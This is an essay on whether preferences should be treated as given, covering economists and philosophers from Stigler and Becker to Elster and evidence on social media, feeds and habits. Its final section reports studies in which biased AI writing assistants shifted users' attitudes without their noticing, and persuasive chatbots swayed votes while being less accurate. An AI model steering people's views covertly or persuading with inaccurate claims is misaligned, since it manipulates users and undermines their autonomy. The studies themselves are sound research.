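Stigler and Becker also have a practical reason for holding tastes constant. Suppose a streaming service raises its prices. An economist who assumes constant tastes predicts that it will lose subscribers, other things being equal, and would have trouble explaining a gain. Either result is easy to explain if the economist can assume a change in tastes whenever it is convenient. Stigler and Becker complain that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", whereas explanations based on prices are constrained by rules, such as that people buy less of a thing when it costs more.

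Policies are hard to evaluate if planners can assume that preferences will change. A planner who wants to replace a car park with a square can answer every objection by predicting that residents will come to like it, and if they don't, he can say that their tastes need more time. He could use the same argument to defend any plan, including one to replace a square with a car park.

This is a good argument against inventing a change of taste after the fact, but not against a theory that specifies in advance which experiences will change which tastes. If the planner predicts that people who live beside the square will support it within a year and that people across town will not, a survey can test his prediction.

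Economists who hold tastes constant can also invent explanations. Nobody can directly observe a listener's skill at appreciating music, so an economist could assume whatever amount of it fits the sales figures. According to an essay in Mises Daily, Stigler and Becker define changes in taste out of existence by relabelling them as changes in "consumption capital", their term for such skill. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask others to judge it by how useful its predictions are. A designer can accept their demand for testable explanations without accepting that tastes never change. Anyone who says that a product changed what people want should say how, and what evidence would show otherwise.

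### Deciding for other people

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi defends deferring to preferences on moral grounds. His principle of *preference autonomy* holds that, in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." The political theorist de Vita rejects the principle in *Individual preferences and social justice* but acknowledges its immense influence on welfare economics.

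Harsanyi reaches the principle by criticising its rivals. He objects to the view of some earlier utilitarians that only pleasure is good for people, because people want many other things. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a later paper, adds that people want real success and real love, and would not accept an illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference. The philosopher G. E. Moore had proposed that certain states of mind, such as those involved in friendship and enjoying art, are good in themselves. Harsanyi replies that people do not live for such states alone, and that he cannot see how anyone would prove that they should.

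Preference autonomy treats people's own preferences as the authority, but those preferences can still change over time and be shaped by design. A designer could respect a user's wishes today and completely different wishes next year. The principle also does not protect users from a company that creates the wishes it satisfies, as when alerts make people want more alerts.

Even Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice when deciding what is best for society. He argues that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Someone's malice may be entirely his own, so excluding it must rest on a moral judgment about which preferences should count. Harsanyi's principle is most persuasive in a narrower form. An expert who thinks a product is bad for a competent adult should be able to point to something that adult cares about, or would care about with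 a clearer head.

### Wants that production creates

John Kenneth Galbraith thought that economists deferred to preferences without asking where they came from. In his book *The Affluent Society*, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Economists justify producing more goods by pointing to the urgency of the wants those goods satisfy.
2. In a rich society, production itself creates many of these wants, through advertising and through people's desire to keep up with their neighbours.
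3. A process cannot be justified by wants that it creates.
4. Therefore, people in a rich society may be no better off when it produces more.

In the chapter *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and for chamber pots the next. If he cannot help this, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he has bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirs them to greater effort, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith objects when the process of satisfying a want also produces it, not merely when the want has a strange origin.

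In his 1961 reply, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek argued that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want nearly everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels before there were any. If a want were unimportant because people would not have it without the product, literature and every other art would be unimportant. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy poetry, and few people think this makes the enjoyment worthless.

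Hayek also distinguishes influencing wants from determining them. No single producer can decide what people will want, because its rivals are also trying to influence them and consumers learn more from one another than from any advertisement. He admits that if a producer could, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". That concession matters more for a company that sets the default for most of a country's phones than for a cereal maker with many competitors, because the phone company influences both its customers and the friends they learn from.

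Hayek is right that a learned want can be as important as an innate one, but his example does not fully rebut the story of the demons. Someone who learns to love Jane Austen gains a new pleasure, while the man with the demons gains only relief from a craving and would be just as well off with neither the craving nor the shirts. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to ask whether people are better off with the want and the product than with neither. The designer cannot judge this from the strength of the want, because a craving can be as strong as a love of literature.

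Galbraith also argues that if advertisers can create a want, it cannot be very urgent, since a hungry man does not need to be told that he needs food. This is a mistake, because people sometimes have to be told about things they urgently need. Stigler and Becker point out that people will not eat berries to prevent scurvy unless they know that the berries contain vitamin C.

Stigler and Becker argue that advertising changes how much people believe they get from a product and leaves their tastes unchanged. If a campaign convinces a buyer that a $100 ring will bring her two units of prestige instead of one, the price of prestige falls for her from $100 to $50 a unit. They say this works whether or not the belief is correct. But if it is false, the buyer has a complaint against the advertiser even if her tastes have not changed.

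Their account of fashion even supports part of Galbraith's conclusion. Distinction is scarce, so when some people gain it by buying new clothes, others lose it and must spend more to catch up. Everyone can end up spending more for the same standing, though nobody's tastes have changed. What remains of the dependence effect is therefore the point that sales show people want a product given everything else on the market, but not that the product has made them better off.

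### What institutions teach people to want

In "Endogenous Preferences" (1998), the American economist Samuel Bowles extended the question beyond advertising, arguing that markets, workplaces and schools influence people's values and tastes as well as distributing goods. He used research by the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, who found that people whose jobs let them make their own decisions came to value independence more, including in their children. A firm that assumes workers are obedient and designs jobs accordingly may therefore help to make them more obedient.

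Bowles distinguishes a change in preferences from a response to a new situation. Someone who whispers in a library and shouts at a football match has the same preferences in both places. Preferences are endogenous only if experience has a lasting effect that people carry into other situations. The same test is helpful for products, such as an app that holds back phone alerts. If people check their phones less only while the app is running, it has changed their situation. If they still check less after deleting it, their preferences may have changed too.

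In later work, Bowles often discussed an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Bowles argued that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. A planner who treated parents' consideration for the teachers as fixed, and expected the fine to add to it, would have predicted fewer late parents.

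It is less certain that the parents' preferences changed. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents may have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, which would be a change in their beliefs. Stigler and Becker would probably look for this sort of explanation. But the planner's prediction fails either way, because the fine changed the behavior the planner had taken as given.

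### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In "Sour Grapes" (1982), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the story to criticise utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps him from grapes he does not want. But Elster points out that the fox stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster calls a preference formed this way an *adaptive preference*.

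People also change their preferences for better reasons than adaptation, and Elster tries to distinguish the two. A farm labourer who dreads the city may move there and come to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, he will probably still prefer it after going home, but if he has merely resigned himself to it, he will go back to preferring the countryside. Elster therefore treats reversibility as an imperfect sign of adaptation, because an addict's preferences may also persist.

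Elster also distinguishes adaptation from deliberate self-control. A Stoic who trains herself to want less does so knowingly, by learning to enjoy what she has, while the fox starts to disparage what he lacks without noticing that his preferences have changed. Adaptation does not require a manipulator. Elster argues that subjects' contentment with little suits their rulers, but arises because constant frustration would be unbearable for the subjects. Users may likewise resign themselves to a bad product without the company that sells it planning this.

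Elster tentatively offers a formal test. A person's preferences pass if a change in the options available to him never reverses his ranking of any two options. The fox may lose interest in grapes, but this should not make him switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. Someone who reversed a ranking because he had learned something would wrongly fail the test, so failing is a reason to investigate rather than proof of adaptation.

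Elster also suggests a simpler check. If someone wants to do something and knows she is free not to, her desire did not come from necessity. A company could apply this check by letting people switch off location tracking. Those who leave it on, knowing they could switch it off, have not merely resigned themselves to it, though they may have other bad reasons for their choice, such as habit.

The Industrial Revolution shows why adaptation makes societies hard to compare. Elster imagines villagers who are satisfied with village life, move into industrial towns and acquire more ambitious wants. These invented scores satisfy the conditions he sets:

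| | Village | Early industrial town | Richer industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the villagers' wants | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Judged by the townspeople's wants | 4 | 7 | 12 |

The villagers prefer the village, but once they live in the town, they prefer the town. If planners know only these rankings, they have no basis for a decision. If they can compare amounts of satisfaction, they should recommend the village, because villagers with their old wants score 10 and townspeople with their new ones score 7. Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. He thinks people may gain more from no longer limiting their wants to what they can get than they lose in satisfaction.

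That is a judgment about the value of autonomy, and a utilitarian might reject it. But the example is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid such judgments by relying only on preferences. Stigler and Becker's practical worry was partly correct, because preferences alone may not determine which option is best when they change along with the options. Still, the difficulty of deciding is not evidence that the preferences stayed the same.

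### Wanting little

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea of adaptive preferences to poverty. Sen worried that a government that measures only satisfaction will overlook people who have been poor for a long time, because they learn to take pleasure in small mercies. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, though widows were an especially deprived group.

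Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and lacked reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it. Later they began to demand better conditions from local officials. This is one reason Nussbaum relies on her list of capabilities instead of on how satisfied people are.

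The philosopher H. E. Baber objected that many supposedly adaptive preferences are not adaptive. A woman who stays in a bad job because she would otherwise go hungry does not prefer bad jobs. She would take a better one if she could, and the problem is her lack of good options. The objection fits many of the usual examples, and it guards against condescendingly assuming that poor people do not know what they want. It fits the Singur widows less well, because the survey asked them about their health rather than about a choice. They may have judged their health by a lower standard, or thought it improper to complain.

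People may say they are content with a product because they are resigned to it or because they have had no other options. In either case, a designer should let them try an alternative before relying on their answer. If people say they are content with the only bus that serves their village, the bus company has learned little about what they would think of a better one. It could run a second route for a few months and ask again. Some passengers might have wanted the new route all along, and others might discover that they want it after using it.

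### Preferences that people make up when asked

So far the argument has assumed that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, whatever the origin of those preferences. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that this is often untrue. In experiments they published in 1971, they asked people to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
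- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between a safer bet and a riskier one, worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). Many people chose the safer bet, but when asked to price each bet separately, they often put the higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. A likely explanation is that people think mostly about the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the amount they could win when they set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

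If these people had a settled preference between the bets, one of the two methods must have measured it wrongly, and the answers don't show which. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the result.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003), in "Coherent Arbitrariness", tried to influence prices with an obviously irrelevant number. They showed 55 business students six products and had them write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of them actually had to buy something on the basis of their answers. The researchers then compared the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest:

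| Product | Average offer, lowest numbers | Average offer, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered between two and three and a half times as much as those with low numbers. But in both groups the average offer was higher for the keyboard than for the trackball, and higher for the rare wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues concluded that people can be quite consistent about which things are worth more, even when chance has set how much they offer overall. Market data can therefore look orderly even if preferences are partly arbitrary.

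The 55 students were split into fifths of only 11, so the exact figures are unreliable. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis ran similar experiments in 2012 and found very weak effects. Random numbers probably influence people less when they know a product well and have often bought it. A supermarket has little reason to think its customers decide what bread is worth to them only when they reach the till. A company that asks people what they would pay for a device they have never seen should be much more cautious. So should researchers who run field experiments in which they ask people how much money they would need to give up social media.

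Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people form preferences from their values and reasons for acting, which may be more stable than the preferences themselves. AI developers often leave these reasons out when they fit a reward function, a numerical score for ranking outcomes, to people's choices. A person who cares about both privacy and convenience may not have decided how much of one she would give up for the other until an app asks for her location. Her answer then depends partly on how the app asks, even if she has cared about both for years.

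### What people would want if they knew more

Economists and philosophers who accept some of these objections often propose to serve *informed preferences*, the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought carefully. Harsanyi's account of preference autonomy already included this idea. It distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her *true* preferences, which she would have with full information, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind.

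Factual mistakes are the easiest case. In an example from Harsanyi's later paper, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although A would cure him and B would not. He wants B only because he wants to recover and mistakenly thinks B will cure him. A doctor who recommends A serves Ron's own aim. Informed preferences provide a fixed input here, because Ron's wish to recover does not depend on which medicine the doctor offers.

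Addiction is a harder case. Harsanyi says that if an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without a drug, and seriously tries to stop, then stopping is his informed preference even if he keeps giving in. If he reflects carefully and decides to continue, then continuing is his informed preference. Patients in great pain may reasonably differ about whether to take strong painkillers. Freud refused them in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, though most people would probably choose otherwise. Harsanyi also disregards what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

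The theory depends on informed preferences, which nobody can observe. Harsanyi acknowledges that they are theoretical constructs, unlike the choices people actually make. Someone therefore has to estimate them, and a company that does so can easily conclude that its users would want its product if they understood it. Qizilbash (2021), in *Informed Preference Consequentialism, Contractarianism and Libertarian Paternalism*, argues that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein implicitly rely on a view of this kind when they recommend steering people towards better choices without removing options. The economist Robert Sugden rejects such steering and prefers to judge an economy by the opportunities it gives people to make agreements they want to make. Under his approach, planners don't have to guess at ideal preferences, but they have no basis for judging whether a company did wrong by shaping what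 people wanted before they made an agreement.

Information can also change the person who receives it. Elster considers a policy of bringing people up alternately in the city and the countryside so that they can make an informed choice between the two. He says they would know more but have less character. Glasses with a camera pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone who has worn them for a year knows more about them but has also had time to get used to them.

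Information does not undo adaptation either. A woman who has learned to expect little might read every relevant fact about nutrition and wages and still not want much for herself. Elster concludes that people's current preferences are not a sufficient guide, because two people may have the same preference even if only one of them arrived at it freely. Anyone who wants to know how much weight a preference deserves has to find out how the person acquired it.

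The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that people's desires change over time, so it is unclear which of them a theory of welfare should count. Harsanyi answers that it should count only a person's present informed preferences. This gives a definite answer at any moment, but the answer may change over time. Suppose that informed people reject spectacles with a camera before the product goes on sale, and that equally informed people approve of them after five years of use. Harsanyi's rule opposes selling the spectacles in the first year but supports continuing to sell them in the sixth. A company that knew this would happen could bring about the later approval by launching the product anyway.

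One reply is to give up preferences as the final standard. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, followed to their conclusion, would lead him to adopt happiness instead. That standard would stay the same while people's wants change. But it would bring back the objection that people want real achievements and real friends, and it would favour the contented villagers in Elster's example over the ambitious townspeople.

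Informed preferences therefore work as a fixed input when people's aims stay the same across the available designs and only their knowledge of the means differs. An experiment like the one proposed for the public count of likes can help check this. If people who started with the camera and those who started without it largely agree after using both versions, their ranking probably does not depend on which one they had first. If each group still prefers the version it started with, more information is unlikely to settle the disagreement, and the designer has to decide whose judgment to follow and why.

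## Evidence on how stable preferences are and what changes them

Many examples in the dispute over whether to take preferences as given are imaginary or very small, such as Elster's villagers or the 55 business students. They show how a preference could change when the options change. A designer also needs to know how often this happens, how fast, and whether products cause it. Researchers have gathered a lot of evidence, but much of it concerns something other than preferences.

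### Habits, attitudes, beliefs and preferences

A woman picks up her phone as soon as she wakes. This is a *habit*, something she does in a familiar situation without deciding to. She may think badly of social media, which is an *attitude*, a favourable or unfavourable view of something. She may expect that a friend abroad has written overnight, which is a *belief*. And she may rather have another half hour of sleep than half an hour with the phone, which is a *preference*.

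Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If she starts leaving the phone in the kitchen, she may lose the habit without changing what she thinks or wants. If her friend moves home and stops writing at night, she may check less because she no longer expects a message.

Researchers often measure one of these things and write about another. Screen time records behaviour, which can depend on all four. Studies of political polarisation often ask people how warmly they feel towards the other party, but a voter can come to detest the other party without changing what they want from the government. Even the largest survey of economic preferences, reported in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), measured trust by asking people whether they assume that others have only the best intentions. The paper acknowledges that this is at least partly a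 belief.

### Patience in 76 countries

The survey covered 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together have about 90% of the world's population. Interviewers for the 2012 Gallup World Poll asked about patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and two kinds of reciprocity (returning favours and punishing unfairness).

To measure patience, Falk and colleagues asked each person to choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum in 12 months. They raised the later sum after each choice to take the money today and lowered it after each choice to wait. Five choices placed each person at one of 32 levels of patience. The money was hypothetical, but they had picked their questions by testing which ones best predicted choices in experiments with real stakes. They also scaled the sums to household income in each country.

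Average preferences differed a great deal between countries, but most of the variation was among people in the same country. Differences between countries accounted for only 13.5% of the variation in patience among individuals, and between 7% and 12.3% for the other five traits.

Average patience was 0.94 standard deviations higher in the United States, Canada and Australia than in South America, a large gap. But if scores in both regions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, a randomly chosen South American will be more patient than a randomly chosen person from the other three countries about a quarter of the time. A bank that designs one savings app for patient countries and another for impatient ones will therefore give many customers an app that doesn't suit them.

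Some of the variation within countries must be measurement error, because some people answer carelessly or misunderstand a question. If 40% of the variation in patience scores were error, differences between countries would account for 22.5% of what remained. Most of the variation would still be within countries, so the survey is good evidence that people do not share these preferences. It cannot show whether the preferences are stable, because it measured each person only once.

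### Whether people stay as willing to take risks

Willingness to take risks is the preference that researchers have tracked most thoroughly. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people whom long-running surveys had questioned more than once, in some cases 20 years apart. The surveys contained 358 measures of risk preference, of three types:

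| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation between measures of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | Whether a person is generally willing to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky conduct | How often someone drank alcohol in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in a task | How often someone picks the riskier lottery | 0.25 | 0.20 |

*Reliability* here is the share of the measured differences between people that is not random error. It is about three-fifths when people say how willing they are to take risks, but only about a quarter when they choose between lotteries. An economist who ran a lottery task twice might therefore see many people change rank and mistake measurement error for unstable preferences.

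Self-reports were more stable. People's relative positions shifted over the years, but stated willingness was only somewhat less stable than major personality traits such as extraversion, and its stability peaked in middle age. This is moderately good news for designers who rely on such answers over the few years that most products last.

The measures hardly agree with one another, which is the larger difficulty. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Random error cannot explain correlations this low. If a question with a reliability of 0.61 and a task with a reliability of 0.25 measured exactly the same thing, the correlation between them would be about 0.39 (the square root of 0.61 × 0.25). Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.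 They doubt that all these measures capture one underlying trait.

An earlier study, however, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), used 39 measures and found evidence of a general and stable factor of risk preference. The two results are compatible if a general tendency exists but contributes only a little to each measure. The designer of an investment app still should not use customers' answers about whether they enjoy dangerous sports to predict how they will feel about losing money.

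These correlations also compare people with each other, so they miss any change that is the same for everyone, including one caused by technology. If a betting app made all its users more willing to gamble by the same amount, the correlation between their earlier and later scores could still be perfect.

Products can make a measure look steadier. Among kinds of risky conduct, smoking had the highest reliability, at 0.91, and ethical conduct had the lowest, at 0.18. People presumably give such consistent answers about smoking partly because nicotine is addictive.

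### The same moral choice, asked again

We might expect people to hold moral views more firmly than views on lotteries. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions varied in eight respects, including the patients' number of dependent children, expected years of life gained, time spent waiting and history of violent crime.

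Each participant had three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The results are for the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and least consistent when there were strong reasons to choose either. People who took more of the patients' features into account also changed their answers more often. This fits the evidence that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

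A changed answer may mean that someone has changed her mind or merely that she was tired. Keswani and colleagues tried to tell these apart by also estimating, from each session's 60 choices, how much weight a person gave to each feature. They then used the weights from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 new choices and counted how often the predictions agreed. Since two sets of weights will sometimes agree by luck, they corrected for chance:

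model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the predictions agree 85% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. If a person's answers to hard cases vary but her weights stay the same, her values are probably steady and her answers noisy. If her weights change, her values may be changing.

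Model stability fell as sessions got further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers split the 404 participants at the median on both measures. Of these, 147 were in the steadier half on both, 153 were in the less steady half on both, and about 50 were in each of the mixed groups. Because the split was at the median, half of the participants count as unsteady on each measure, however steady people are in general.

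The method does not cleanly separate changes in a person's values from noise in their choices. It estimates eight weights from 60 choices, so noisy choices will shift the estimates even if the person's values never change. This may be one reason why people with unsteady answers usually had unsteady weights as well. The researchers also report that the unsteady group's weights shifted more and more over the sessions, but they measured this with a running total of the shifts between sessions, which cannot fall even if the shifts get smaller.

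Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone reveal little. The steadier participants gradually relied on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered most to them. A hospital that wanted to follow public opinion should accept the change only if it came from reflection rather than tiredness. The researchers suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, and pointing out where people have contradicted themselves.

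The difference matters for software that predicts such choices. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse over time. The study lasted days and used hypothetical patients, so it cannot show how views about real patients change over years.

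### Paying people to put down their phones

None of these studies tests whether a technology changes what people want. The best experiment on that question is about social media. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

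Researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of certain apps over three weeks. During those weeks, the group used the apps 56 minutes a day, or 39%, less than the control group. Using the apps less also made it easier to keep using them less, so the group still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

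By Bowles's test, a preference has changed only if the effect outlasts the situation that produced it. The bonus's effect meets this test for at least six weeks, since the payments had stopped. But a weakened habit alone could also explain the result. Stigler and Becker could say that past use makes present use more rewarding and that tastes stayed the same. This distinction matters less to a designer than the fact that current use depends partly on how much use earlier versions of the product encouraged.

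Participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the bonus ended. Someone who expects this and knows that a bonus is coming should start cutting down early, because that will make the paid weeks easier. Participants did so only 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account.

The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a way to set daily time limits on each app. Once someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app, and they usually could not lift the block until the next day. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the apps 22 minutes a day less than people without the feature, a reduction of 16%. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature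 for three weeks.

A person with stable and consistent preferences would not pay for a device that stops her from doing what she wants. These participants apparently preferred less use when they planned the next day and more use when they had the phone in their hand. Screen time reflects only the second preference, so a company that treats it as a measure of what users want is favoring that preference over the first, probably without noticing.

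From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that problems of self-control cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment itself supports 22 of those minutes. The rest comes mainly from modeling the effect of habit over a longer period, under assumptions such as that habits fade at a constant rate. The participants had volunteered after seeing an advertisement, and the researchers guided them in setting limits that matched the use they considered ideal, so a limit that people had to find in a settings menu would probably reduce use less.

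In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth. Using a model, they estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A compulsory limit would therefore annoy many people who have no problem, whereas an optional one lets each person decide which of her conflicting preferences to follow.

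Using an app too much also doesn't necessarily make people worse off. They may waste an hour a day on it and still be glad it exists. Allcott and colleagues found that the bonus raised people's overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. The effect of the limits was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Users who would pay to be rid of a platform

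Some people, though, are not glad that it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They asked in three ways:

1. How much would you need to be paid to deactivate your own account, while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. How much would you need if the other participating students at your university were being paid to deactivate too?
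3. Would you want to be paid, or would you pay, to have the accounts of all participating students deactivated, including yours?

| Average for active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are leaving | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

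The answers are consistent, though they look contradictory. Suppose a student is $24 worse off using TikTok than she would be if nobody used it, because it takes up her evenings. If only she left, she would be $79 worse off than if nobody used it, because she would miss the jokes and the invitations. She would therefore need $55 ($79 − $24) to leave on her own, but would pay $24 for TikTok to disappear. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people who would rather live without a platform why they still used it, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

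The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which have little effect on people who don't use them, to test whether the students simply disliked technology companies or other people staring at their phones. Students wanted to be paid to accept the deactivation of everyone's map app, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain the main result.

The exact amounts are uncertain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have liked the platforms less than those who declined. The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram study thought this had about a 45% chance. Those who thought it more likely were keener on the deactivation, so the doubts probably weakened the result.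 Brookings (2026) reports that the average for TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included, which makes sense because they are left out but don't get to enjoy the videos.

The students in this experiment may have wanted to be included just as much before TikTok existed, and the platform may only have changed what they must do to be included. The experiment therefore does not show that social media change what people want, although it is sometimes read that way. Even if the students' preferences never changed, their use of TikTok would be poor evidence that they prefer a world with it.

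It also identifies a mistake that a careful company could make. If the company switched off a feature for a random 1% of users and they complained, it would learn how people feel about losing the feature while everyone else still has it, but not whether they would like it gone for everyone. The notification trial had the same limitation, because it changed only scattered individuals' phones.

### Political feeds

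Social media companies also choose which posts people see, and many critics believe this has made people more hostile to their political opponents. In the autumn of 2020, academic researchers worked with Meta to test this on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people the newest posts first instead of using the usual ranking. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts people saw from sources who shared their politics by about a third. Both changes altered what people read, and the chronological feed greatly reduced how long they stayed on the platforms, but neither had a detectable effect on polarisation.

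Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reached a similar conclusion about video recommendations. They built a site that imitated YouTube and made its recommendations more partisan for some people than for others. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views.

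An experiment that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 had a different result. They recruited X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and gave them a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hatred of the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others.

| Experiment | Participants | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
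|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first on Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000 | Three months | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000 | Three months | None detected on eight measures |
| Partisan recommendations on an imitation of YouTube (Liu and colleagues) | Nearly 9,000 in four experiments | 23 minutes on average | No detectable polarising effect |
| Hostile posts moved up or down on X, 2024 | About 1,250 | Ten days | Feelings towards the other party moved by about 2 points out of 100 |

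The results do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments changed different things. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain argues that changing how much people see of each side's views often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The researcher also urges caution about the X experiment, which ran at the most heated point of a campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, and measured only short-term effects.

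Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's ordinary ranking around the 2020 election to show less news from untrustworthy sources. This complicates the 2020 results because the control group saw less of that news than it normally would have, and a chronological feed might have compared differently with the usual ranking.

Designers can reasonably expect the choice between a ranked and a chronological feed to make little difference to users' political attitudes over three months. They cannot assume the same about a ranking rule that favours angry posts, so whether they can treat hostility as a constant depends on which designs they are comparing. All four experiments measured attitudes and opinions, not whether people came to want different things from a feed. For example, someone who has spent years reading angry posts may find calm ones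 dull without thinking any worse of the other political party.

### Writing aids and chatbots

Unlike a feed of other people's posts, a writing aid suggests what the user herself might say. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short pieces about public issues such as the death penalty. Some used an assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side. In a survey immediately afterwards, these participants' attitudes had moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the effect.

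Chatbots that argue openly can also change people's minds. Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The version that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that conversations packed with factual claims were the most persuasive. However, the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When they questioned people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

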